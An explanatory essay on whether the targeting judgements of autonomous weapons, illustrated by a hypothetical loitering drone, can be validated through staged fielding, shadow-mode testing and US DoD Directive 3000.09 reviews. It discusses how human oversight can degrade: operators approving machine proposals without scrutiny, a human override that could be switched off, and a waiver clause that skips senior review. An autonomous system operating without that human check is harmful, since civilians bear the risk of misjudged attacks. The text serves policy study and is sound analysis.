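# Staged fielding and operational testing of autonomous weapons: can targeting judgements be validated before deployment?

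## Operational testing and the legal judgements a weapon must make

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some, such as missile interceptors, have been in service for decades, and governments have argued for more than ten years over what limits the newer kinds need. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that hosts those talks, gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding one, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until the talks produce an instrument, the general laws of war apply, and each state largely decides how much a new weapon must be shown to do before soldiers receive it.

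Staged fielding is one proposal for making that decision. An armed force would release a weapon's functions step by step, using evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next. The proposal assumes that trials in realistic scenarios can show in advance whether the software gets its targeting judgements right. Each scenario specifies a combination of place, objects, people, weather, enemy behaviour and orders. A targeting judgement is a decision that the law permits an attack on this object or person, here and now, with this weapon. Fielding a rifle requires no such assumption, because a person makes the judgement at every shot.

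### Selecting a target and homing on one

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and note that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but Lundgren and Wood still used the 2023 wording as their model in November.

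Under the directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. A pilot who fires a homing missile has already picked the aircraft it should hit, and the missile only steers itself there. Some missiles lock on after launch, so crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker locks on. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon sent against the column on the north road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any tank of that model is autonomous, even if the two airframes are identical. As Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer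 robots’?* (2026), the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where.

Software that recommends targets to people also counts as semi-autonomous, provided a person makes the decision. The Pentagon describes its current software this way, and in June 2026 an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The same story, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also reported that revised US targeting doctrine refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A test of software that recommends targets measures the person and the program together, since the person may catch the program's mistakes or approve them. Without that person, there is no one to catch a wrong output before the weapon strikes.

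Military writers often describe this in terms of a loop. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a human "in the loop", who must approve before the machine continues; a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene; and a human "out of the loop". Under the US definition, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, since it will attack if that person does nothing.

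Other governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. In 2018 China listed among their basic characteristics that nobody can stop them once started and that they learn and expand their abilities in use. British doctrine used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Definitions like these exclude most of what an army is likely to field. They can also rule out testing from the start, since, as Lundgren and Wood argue, a weapon that altered its own program in real time almost certainly could not go through the testing that fielding requires. They think the standard view, by contrast, is too broad, because even landmines meet it. The US directive avoids this problem by excluding mines from its scope.

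### One drone, two places

A loitering drone is a small aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then dives onto it. In a hypothetical case, an operator marks an area on a map, orders the drone to find and attack armoured vehicles there for one hour, and launches it. The drone is an autonomous weapon because the operator has chosen a class of target but not a particular vehicle. On its first missions, the area is open, uninhabited desert with an enemy armoured unit somewhere in it. Months later, the operator gives the drone the same order for an area at the edge of a town.

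### The legal rules

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the main rules on whom and what an army may attack.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives (engineers tend to say "discrimination"). Article 48 requires the parties always to tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian property apart from military targets. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 51(3) protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3)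 sets a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack that kills no civilians can still have been unlawful, and one that kills several can have been lawful if the attacker had good reason to expect fewer. A tester therefore can't judge proportionality only by counting casualties afterwards. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", and experienced people disagree about particular cases.

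Article 57 adds precautions for those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise incidental civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must give advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

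These duties fall on people, not on the drone. But an operator who launches it for an hour and stops watching can't cancel the attack, even if the problem would be apparent to someone looking. Either the software has to detect the problem and break off, or the operator has to choose a place and time in which one is very unlikely to arise. The second option looks reasonable in the desert, but less so at the edge of a town, where a market could open within the hour.

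The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation and binds them without a treaty. *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), a Lieber Institute article by the law teacher James Schoettler, quotes a 1997 analysis that President Clinton sent to the Senate. The analysis described the ban on indiscriminate use, including disproportionate attacks, as already customary and applicable to all weapons.

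The Pentagon took much longer to accept the presumption in cases of doubt. In a 1985 study, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would help guerrillas and feed accusations of war crimes, and until 2023 the Pentagon's manual held that customary law contained no such presumption. The July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective, and presents this as the department's view of customary law. Schoettler considers it an open question whether the revision commits the US government as a whole.

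Under the doubt rule, the drone should not attack when its camera picks up something ambiguous. But recognition software typically produces a score, say 0.8 for "armoured vehicle", and neither the Protocol nor the manual's presumption specifies the score below which there is doubt, so someone has to choose a threshold. An engineer who sets it at 0.7 instead of 0.95 has made part of a legal decision about every future attack, probably without thinking of it that way.

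Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to conduct a legal weapons review, which determines whether the weapon's use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Cherry and Johnson say only that the requirement arguably applies to states outside the Protocol; the United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. A review concerns the weapon and its intended uses, so a favourable one doesn't make any particular attack lawful. This works well for an artillery shell, because the reviewer can assess its accuracy and effects and leave a commander to judge each target. With the drone, the software does some of the sorting of targets, and the reviewer can't say much about that sorting without evidence of how the software does it.

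### Four words for testing

Verification tests whether a system meets its specification, while validation tests whether it does what its users need in its intended use. Suppose the drone's specification requires it to recognise 95% of tanks from 1,000 metres in daylight. Engineers can verify that by counting how many tanks it recognises. But if the specification doesn't account for the armoured ambulances that armies also drive, the drone can pass verification and still fail validation by mistaking ambulances for tanks.

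Engineers run developmental testing during design to find faults and check specifications, and they keep conditions controlled so that they can trace a failure to its cause. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it does its job in the field. Under a Pentagon memorandum of September 2026, different organizations may run the two kinds of testing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* suggests that the portfolio manager for unmanned systems would handle developmental testing, while a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment.

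Each element of an operational test is meant to expose failures that laboratory tests miss. Typical users make mistakes that the drone's engineers would avoid. An engineer knows that the camera struggles at dusk and plans around it, while a tired sergeant might mark the search area on last week's map. Realistic surroundings add dust, smoke, radio jamming and unscripted traffic. A live opponent, usually friendly troops playing the enemy, will hide, bait and confuse the drone in ways its designers didn't think of. The Department of Defense directive calls for weapons that work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

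A test also has to count both wrongful engagements, meaning attacks that the law or the weapon's orders did not permit, and failures to attack when the weapon should have. A drone that never attacks would commit no wrongful engagements, but it would be useless. It would also fail the directive's standard, which calls for an acceptable level of risk while the weapon still meets its mission objectives.

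### Three ways for the drone to go wrong

A weapon's range is easier to test than its targeting judgements. Testers fire the weapon and measure how far the shell went. They know beforehand what counts as a correct result, the physics is the same at the test site as at the front, and an enemy who learns the range cannot shorten it. How far these conditions hold for a targeting judgement depends on which kind of mistake the tester is looking for.

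The drone may misidentify an object, for example by taking a combine harvester for an armoured vehicle. This is the failure closest to ordinary engineering. The testers parked the harvester there themselves, so they have a reliable test oracle, meaning a source of the correct answer for a given scenario. Even so, the result in the desert is a poor guide to performance in a town. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misclassifies one civilian vehicle in a thousand. If five civilian vehicles cross the desert area during the hour, the expected number of false alarms is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, or one in 200 missions. If 2,000 pass along the town's ring road, the expected number is two per mission, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. This calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same in town, which it may well not. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the data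 a system meets in use differ from the data used to train or test it, and the shift from desert to town is large.

The drone may also identify an object correctly but misjudge its legal status. The crew of an armoured vehicle may be standing beside it with their hands up, in which case Article 41 of the Protocol forbids making them the object of attack. The vehicle may be a burnt-out wreck, whose destruction would bring no military advantage. Or it may belong to the police, who are generally civilians unless the state has made them part of its armed forces. The drone can also mistake a lawful target for a protected one, such as a farmer's truck that has become a military objective because it carries ammunition to the front. A sharper camera helps with the raised hands but hardly at all with the police vehicle, because the image doesn't show whether the police are part of the armed forces.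 For these judgements, the test oracle has to be a legal ruling on the whole situation, and someone has to write that ruling for every scenario in the test.

Finally, the drone may misjudge how civilian harm weighs against military value. It might correctly recognise an enemy tank standing against the wall of an apartment block. The tank is plainly a military objective, but whether an attack would be lawful depends on how many people are probably inside the building and on the military value of destroying the tank at that moment. That value is much higher if the tank is holding up an advance than if it has a broken track. The drone's sensors provide no information about the advance, which is in the commander's plan. Over empty desert, the commander can weigh harm against value before launch, because the expected civilian harm is close to zero whatever the tank's military value. Near the town,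 the commander would have to make that judgement before anyone had found the tank, or leave it to software.

The desert missions therefore test for the first failure, test for the second only occasionally, and never test for the third. A hundred missions there without an error would be decent evidence that the drone can tell a tank from a rock, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in the apartment block case.

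Test results become less reliable as the enemy adapts. Camouflage and decoys are lawful under Article 37(2), so an enemy who has lost tanks to the drone for a week will cover the rest with netting, set out inflatable decoys and work out what the software responds to. The enemy might also act unlawfully, by feigning civilian status to get close enough to kill or by using civilians to shield a vehicle. Under Article 51(8), the attacker's duties towards those civilians still apply. A test conducted before the enemy changed tactics doesn't show how the drone performs against the new ones, and the people who play the enemy in the next trial can only try the tricks they think of.

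## Proposals to field autonomy in stages

An army that can't settle these questions on a test range could refuse the weapon or field it with the questions unresolved. It could also field only the part of the weapon's autonomy it already trusts, and use that part to learn about the rest. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have proposed versions of this third option since at least 2012, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

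### A forecast before a plan

The early legal case was more a forecast than a plan. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, Anderson and Waxman (2012) expected autonomy to arrive in small steps regardless of what lawyers said. In one of their examples, a small armed robot scouts ahead of peacekeepers who face snipers. At first it looks for the signature of an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. The next version starts the attack itself unless the soldier vetoes it. When it becomes clear that an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, engineers cut the link and leave the robot to its own programming.

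In this sequence, the soldier stops being involved because radio links are vulnerable and combat is fast, regardless of how well the robot has chosen its targets. If autonomy does spread this way, each step will depend on evidence only if someone deliberately makes that a requirement.

Anderson and Waxman proposed that regulation also move in small steps. *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the Opinio Juris blog post that announced their essay, called this a "gradualist approach". They wanted lawyers involved from the research stage, because a state that has already paid for a design will tend to use the legal review to justify it. They considered a treaty ban unworkable, partly because negotiators would never agree on which small step produces the forbidden weapon. Marchant, Allenby and colleagues had already surveyed other ways to govern such weapons, including non-binding "soft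 law", in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*.

One of that group, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, was also trying to write algorithms for distinction and proportionality. Anderson and Waxman suggested that a programmer could start with a fixed list of targets, such as people or weapons that are firing at the robot, and work up to software that infers from general characteristics whether something else is a lawful target. Even the fixed list carries risks for civilians, because a gunman on a crowded balcony is easy to identify as a target but it is hard to judge whether attacking him would be proportionate. In the same essay, Anderson and Waxman describe a hypothetical foreign weapon that attacks only people or positions it has positively identified as hostile and firing, but can't take account of the civilians beside them. They say the United States would not consider that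 weapon legal.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposed another intermediate version, a weapon that fires on its own but requests higher authorisation when it estimates that civilian harm would exceed a set level. They also argued that a weapon with a fairly poor ability to recognise civilians might be lawful over the open ocean, under the sea or in an uninhabited desert, but that distinction would be very difficult in a town. They expected these weapons to be used in places with more civilians as the technology improved, and they wanted lawyers and engineers to turn the legal requirements into ones that can be measured in tests. But they left it to states to converge on standards over time, and did not specify what test result would justify moving a weapon from empty areas to populated ones.

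### Treating the weapon like a medical resident

In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), the test analysts Porter, McAnally and colleagues proposed a scheme with actual gates, called Graded Autonomy with Limited Capability Fielding. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The scheme is meant for systems that do several tasks requiring different skills, could seriously hurt people if they failed, and haven't yet been proven trustworthy around people in the real world. It also requires that simulation can't provide enough assurance, since testers could otherwise rely on it. A robot neurosurgeon would qualify because brains differ from one person to the next, millimetres matter, and a simulation good enough to replace live operations would be extremely hard to build.

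Hospitals face the same problem with new doctors, and Porter and colleagues propose adopting their solution almost unchanged. A new resident does low-risk tasks while an experienced doctor watches, ready to step in. During riskier work the resident doesn't act, but the supervisor may ask what the resident would do next. Residents who keep giving good answers get less supervision on low-risk tasks and start doing riskier ones under supervision.

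For a weapon, the equivalent of asking the resident is shadow mode, in which the system runs a function in the field and records what it would have done, but can't act on the result. In the proposal's example, testers first certify an autonomous fighter aircraft with several roles for reconnaissance alone. While doing reconnaissance in operations or exercises, the aircraft also records what it would have done with its riskier functions, such as electronic attack on enemy equipment. If the records satisfy evaluators, they approve electronic attack, but a human must approve each engagement. The process then repeats with riskier tasks and less supervision. According to the proposal, Tesla does something partly similar with its cars.

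Testers can freeze the decision software and collect its outputs, so it doesn't need to learn during fielding. It does have to log its decisions and the conditions in which it made them; Porter and colleagues see no other feasible way to get the data. The riskier functions also have to exist already, in the form that will go into production. The whole weapon is therefore in the field from the first day, with most of it switched off, whereas in ordinary incremental development an army fields a first version while engineers are still building the second.

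Testing in the field is attractive because everything the weapon encounters there is real. On a test range, friendly F-35s have to stand in for enemy stealth fighters. If an autonomous fighter doesn't attack them, testers can't easily tell whether it malfunctioned or correctly recognised them as friendly.

Porter and colleagues give no pass mark. Evaluators judge whether the system is competent enough for the next level, and how many recorded decisions they need for that is a separate statistical question. Two of their colleagues, Tate and Sparrow (2018), had already explained in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* why a single exam isn't enough. A marksman can prove that he can hit a target at 400 metres by hitting it, but nobody can prove that something will never happen. Armies may nevertheless need convincing evidence that a machine will never shoot a civilian, which they don't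 try to show for an infantryman.

Tate and Sparrow suggest counting the entire test history as evidence, including faults that engineers found and removed. They would call a system dependable only to the extent that testers had tried as hard as possible to show that it was undependable and failed. By that standard, even a long log of uneventful patrols is weak evidence, and evaluators should test the weapon in the conditions where they expect it to fail.

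### Approval that can lapse

In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic, a philosopher, and Regan, a law professor, ask what a state must do to prepare for war justly. They endorse graded autonomy, but they quote it from a later publication by Heather Wojton, a co-author of the 2020 roadmap, and others. Their support is therefore not separate evidence that the scheme works.

They are also stricter about where the weapon is used. They propose that testers define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they expect the weapon to perform as intended, and that the army field it gradually within that range. Rules written in advance should specify which changes to the software, training data, use or surroundings require testers to repeat some of their work, and which require them to start again. A change that requires more testing may also reopen the legal review.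 The journal version, *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), keeps the gradual deployment and repeated testing. It also accepts that testers may have to tolerate some risk of failure and concentrate on making failures harmless.

Those rules respond to changes in the weapon or its surroundings. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a case they would miss. Drones on a month-long operation kill several civilians because the software misclassifies people when it sees a pattern in the region's traditional clothing from one particular angle. Testers had checked typical regional clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons have such incidents, and each commander may think his own was an isolated accident. Neither the software nor the region has changed during the month.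 Only people's knowledge of the drone could change, and nobody has combined the reports.

Kwik therefore wants legal approval to be provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after deployment, including on civilian harm, and could immediately add restrictions, such as a ban on using the drones where people commonly wear such clothing. Units would also share reports with each other so that commanders could act before a review is finished, since even a quick one might take longer than the month.

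Kwik would accept several responses from a platoon commander who has seen the pooled reports. The commander could stop using the drones, fly them only after other surveillance has found no local civilians, or keep them for defensive tasks where no locals are present. Kwik would not accept a commander who flew them after checking only that nobody nearby was wearing distinctive clothes, because the reports show just that the victims were local civilians, and any link to clothing is still a guess. The commander should act on the broadest plausible explanation until someone has evidence for a narrower one. This rule is sensible for any staged programme, but it usually means grounding more drones than a narrower explanation would require.

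The proposals differ in what they stage and in who may let a weapon move on.

| Proposal | What changes in steps | Evidence for the next step | Who decides | What sends a weapon back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Waxman; Anderson and colleagues | Supervision, target types, places with more civilians | Legal review, with legal terms turned into engineering tests | States through their reviews; commanders for each use | No set trigger |
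| Porter and colleagues | Functions, from least to most risky; supervision | A formal test of the least risky function, then shadow-mode records from the field | Testers and evaluators | Changes to the decision software lead to retesting |
| Davidovic and Regan | Functions and supervision, inside a defined envelope | Tests in actual conditions; shadow testing | Testers together with legal reviewers, under rules set in advance | A new environment, use, update or set of training data |
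| Kwik | No planned promotion; the approval itself is provisional | Results of past deployments, including civilian harm | Legal reviewers; commanders in the field | A pattern of failures, even if nothing about the weapon has changed |

An army would presumably want detailed procedures both for moving a weapon up to a more autonomous stage and for moving it back down. Porter and colleagues explain the first in much more detail than the second, and Kwik does the reverse.

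### The loitering drone in four stages

Suppose an army applies all this to the drone that hunts armoured vehicles for an hour. It first approves the drone for reconnaissance over the desert, without a warhead. When the drone finds an armoured vehicle, it reports the position. The software that would steer an attack runs in shadow mode and records which object the drone would have dived on, when, and with what score. Analysts compare the log with what patrols and other aircraft learned about the same objects, mostly to find misidentifications.

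If they are satisfied with the log, the drone flies armed over the desert, and an operator must approve every attack. Under the US definition it is not yet an autonomous weapon, because a person selects each target. Meanwhile, unarmed drones of the same model begin flying in shadow mode over the edge of the town.

These flights are probably the most useful part of the programme for the time they take. With the invented error rate and traffic from the earlier example, ten hours over the town would produce about 20 wrongly marked civilian vehicles, while the desert would take about 200 hours to produce one. The desert missions could therefore take a long time to expose the fault, and each of them now carries a warhead.

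At the next gate, the army drops the approval requirement in the desert. The operator there only watches and can veto attacks, so the drone has become an autonomous weapon. Near the town, it now flies armed but attacks only with approval. Here it starts to encounter police vehicles, surrendering crews and farm trucks that may be carrying ammunition. Each time the operator refuses an attack the software proposed, the refusal is logged with a reason.

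A loitering drone destroys itself when it attacks, so its log of the decision survives only if transmitted before impact. If jamming blocks the transmission, evaluators could have good data on the attacks that operators refused but very little on those that went ahead.

In the final stage, the drone could attack near the town without an operator's approval. Before allowing this, someone has to be satisfied that the software can handle cases like the tank beside the apartment block, and the logs help least with that decision. They show whether the software proposed an attack, but not how much destroying the tank mattered to the commander at the time, unless someone recorded it. The scheme doesn't require every weapon to reach the final stage, so an army could reasonably stop before it and keep requiring the operator's approval near towns permanently.

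### Who carries the risk

Any stage with a warhead tests the software in combat, and the people under the drone are harmed if it fails. The comparison with medicine is weakest on this point. Unlike a farmer at the edge of the town, a surgical resident's patient needs the operation, has usually agreed to it, and has a supervising doctor who is there for the patient's sake.

A defender of staging can argue that it reduces the farmer's exposure, because the army begins with the least dangerous function, and Porter and colleagues would let a system gather shadow-mode data in training exercises as well as in operations. Without the drone, the farmer would still be living in a war. Davidovic and Regan want testers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including human beings. If the alternative is unguided artillery, a supervised drone may well be less dangerous to the farmer.

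That only works if someone makes the comparison and publishes enough of it for others to check. Kwik concedes that iterative assessment does not prevent the first failures, only their repetition. The objection is weak against unarmed reconnaissance, at least as far as killing is concerned, but strong against armed flights near the town. An army that goes ahead with those flights is accepting a risk to civilians partly to gain information, and it should say so.

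### What the logs miss

None of these writers claims that a clean record in the desert qualifies a drone for the town. Davidovic and Regan treat a new environment as a reason to test again, and shadow flights over the town would supply evidence from there. But it is hard to decide what counts as new. Davidovic and Regan admit that a model may recognise objects well in one region and badly in another for reasons nobody anticipated. The same town could be a new environment at harvest time, or after a few thousand refugees arrive on overloaded tractors. Retesting after every such change would keep the drone on the ground, but a rule that required retesting only in new locations would not cover the refugees' arrival.

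Supervised attacks also exclude severe jamming, because an operator can approve an attack only while the radio link works. But jamming is one of the main reasons Anderson and Waxman gave for removing the human operator, and heavy jamming usually means a capable enemy. The army would then be removing the operator in conditions that its supervised attacks never covered. Unarmed shadow flights can fill part of this gap, because a drone that returns can bring its log back without a radio link.

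An operator's approvals may be poor evidence of a drone's judgement. Anderson and Waxman warned that people in pressured and confusing situations often trust a machine's judgement over their own, citing the Iranian airliner that the crew of a US warship with the Aegis combat system shot down in the 1980s. If an operator approves 98 of a drone's 100 proposed attacks after studying each one, the approvals are good evidence in the drone's favour. They are almost no evidence if the operator just glanced at the screen and pressed the button, yet the log would look the same. A senior surgeon can correct a resident because the surgeon knows more, but a sergeant watching the drone's own camera feed may have no information that the software lacked.

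Porter and colleagues accept that a human safety net works only for tasks that people can meaningfully oversee. As partial remedies, operators could record their own decision before seeing the software's proposal, and trainers could insert proposals they know are wrong into exercises and count how many are approved. These measures take time, though, and wouldn't suit an operator with four seconds to decide.

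Shadow mode can't show the effects of an attack, however many hours the drone flies. The log may show that the drone would have attacked a truck at 14:10, but not whether the driver would have jumped clear or the wall behind would have fallen on someone. It also can't show how the enemy would have adapted, because the drone never attacks. A drone with an excellent shadow record might therefore do much worse a week after its first real strike.

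How much this matters depends on the judgement. For identification, shadow mode has an advantage over real attacks, because analysts can follow the truck home and find out what it was, while a strike would destroy much of the evidence. Shadow mode is also of some use for proportionality, because the legal test is the harm the attacker expected. Evaluators can compare the software's estimate of the people in a building at 14:10 with the best count they can get of who was inside. They can't use the log to check a forecast of how the building would have collapsed, because that would require data from real explosions. They also can't check the military advantage of a strike that nobody carried out.

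### Updates and impatience

All of this evidence concerns one version of the software. Porter and colleagues recommend regression testing after changes, which means repeating earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. However, they see no clear way to do this robustly, cheaply and quickly. Davidovic and Regan would save effort by repeating only the tests that a change affects. That requires knowing which tests those are, but Porter and colleagues warn that a new module connected to a single component can still alter everything downstream of it. The problem gets worse if the software keeps learning in use, because each version may in effect be a new weapon.

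An army that has kept its sensor recordings can at least replay them through the new version and look for decisions that differ. This costs little, and it would catch an update that starts marking ambulances as targets. Replaying recordings won't help much if the update comes with a new camera. Recorded vehicles also don't react to anything the drone does.

Freezing the software keeps the old evidence applicable for longer, but Kwik points out that the weapon then copes less well with changing circumstances and with opponents who adapt.

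An army at war might not respect the gates. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes a security dilemma, in which each state's preparations make the others feel less safe. A state that can't see what its rival's software does, and fears losing to machines that act faster than people, has a reason to deploy first and test later. Monitoring also takes staff, communications and surveillance aircraft that commanders want for the next attack. Kwik acknowledges that armies rarely adopt many of the mechanisms the framework needs.

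Graded autonomy is especially easy to rush, because the weapon already has the riskier functions. Anderson and colleagues observed that anyone who can build a nearly autonomous weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to operate without the human. A general who is losing might only need to change a setting, rather than wait for a factory to deliver an autonomous drone.

Supporters of staging can reply that it relieves some of the pressure, since troops get a useful reconnaissance drone now instead of waiting many years for a complete one. Davidovic and Regan also want states to reassure one another by making public commitments and sharing general information about how they test. These measures might slow a peacetime race, but they seem unlikely to stop an army from skipping a stage in a war that was going badly. An army could make stages harder to skip, for instance by delivering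 the reconnaissance drones without warheads and leaving the unlocking codes with an authority outside the operational chain of command. It would have to set this up in peacetime and accept the delay once the fighting started.

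## What official rules require testers to do

The United States already requires some gates of this kind. The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. In December 2024 its operational test office added a manual on testing systems that use AI. The directive sets out the requirements a weapon must meet and who must approve it, and the manual sets out what evidence test organisations should collect. Neither the directive nor the manual's procedures mention distinction or proportionality by name. They require evidence of the weapon's performance, and how much that evidence reveals about a targeting judgement depends on how testers interpret a few clauses.

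### What a test has to show

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic surroundings against an enemy who adapts. They must provide the same confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend, or else break off or get further input from the operator, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the same requirements, however the Pentagon buys them.

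The limits on time and area are the easiest to test. Testers can give the loitering drone a marked area and an hour, jam its satellite navigation, and see whether it strays or is still searching after 61 minutes. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the directive's 2012 version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon with no bounds in time and geography. The 2012 version limited only time. But the directive sets no maximum, so a drone could search an entire province for a month and still pass, provided its commander intended those limits.

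The phrase "as anticipated" is harder to interpret. Suppose the drone dives on anything shaped like a tank, including burnt-out wrecks and tanks whose crews are surrendering. If the manufacturer has described this accurately and the commander knows about it, the drone functions as anticipated. It makes no legal judgement, so the commander must send it only where such mistakes are very unlikely, which is a sensible way to use a crude weapon over empty desert. A drone can therefore meet this part of the standard by being predictable, even if it is bad at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

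The directive defines failure more broadly than most engineers would, including failures that result from human error, enemy decoys, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A drone that attacks an inflatable tank has therefore failed, even if its software worked as programmed. Testers can set out inflatable tanks, but they can't stage a situation that nobody has anticipated, so the army has to rely on monitoring after fielding for failures of that kind.

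### How much confidence is sufficient

The 2012 directive said that testing and training "will ensure" these results. Scharre calls the 2023 wording "a softer requirement". The change may matter less than it seems, because the stated aim of the directive's testing section is still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. No finite number of trials could ensure that a drone will never hit a tractor, so the new wording is closer to what testing can achieve.

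The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It requires the Under Secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected would help answer how safe a weapon must be. It also ties the amount of testing to the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so the same drone should need stronger evidence for the town than for the desert.

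The 2023 revision tightened some other clauses and loosened several.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other environmental or operational limits |
| Enemy in the tests | Adaptive | Adaptive, and "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Software tests after a change | A regression test | The best methods available to the Pentagon |
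| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed sites and vehicles | Also those controlled from elsewhere, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Who can request a waiver of senior review | Three senior officials together | Any one of four |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | Not mentioned in the waiver clause |

### Who approves, and who is exempt

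Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the Under Secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. The third is the Under Secretary for research before development and the Under Secretary for acquisition before fielding.

The review before development mostly covers plans, since there is no finished weapon to test. Officials check that the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment", that someone has planned realistic tests, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. They also check that the design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets". This is about as close as the directive comes to distinction, and Scharre considers it an important addition. Before fielding, officials check test results, training, monitoring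 and the final legal review, but no item deals specifically with non-targets.

They could still reach the question through the definition of an "unintended engagement", because the tests should show that such engagements are acceptably rare. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. To apply the second part, a tester has to decide which collateral damage would have been excessive. That is a proportionality judgement, and the directive provides no method for making it.

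An engagement can also be wrongful without being unintended. If the drone attacks a farm tractor, the attack is both. If a commander wrongly believes that the local police belong to the army and sends the drone after their vehicles, the attack is intended but unlawful. A test that counted only unintended engagements would record the second mission as a success.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, but they must still go through the same testing. The exemptions cover purely semi-autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment. They also cover supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre points out that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the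 attacks to be sudden or massed. These defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. However, aircraft count as equipment, so the exemptions can include a missile system capable of mistaking an airliner for a bomber.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Scharre describes as an escape clause from the approval process. The lack of an exception for legal reviews is probably less serious than it looks, because the waiver applies only to the senior review, and other parts of the directive separately require testing and a legal review. On paper, a drone that the army rushes to the front still needs both, but three senior officials would no longer check that they had been done.

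### The staged drone under these rules

The directive doesn't fit the loitering drone's four-stage programme neatly. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so reconnaissance flights without a warhead fall outside it. Armed flights on which an operator approves every attack appear semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review. But graded autonomy requires the software for independent attacks to be on board from the start, and a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review. The army could argue that a function running in shadow mode is not yet a mode of operation. On Scharre's reading, any weapon that has an autonomous mode must be reviewed, so the army would need its first approval before formal development, long before the desert flights produced any logs.

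The directive comes closest to staged fielding in its rules for moving a weapon to a new environment, such as from the desert to a town. Since 2023, an approved weapon has needed two new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets, "intended operational environments" or expected countermeasures differ so much from the approved ones that they fall outside the earlier approval. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential".

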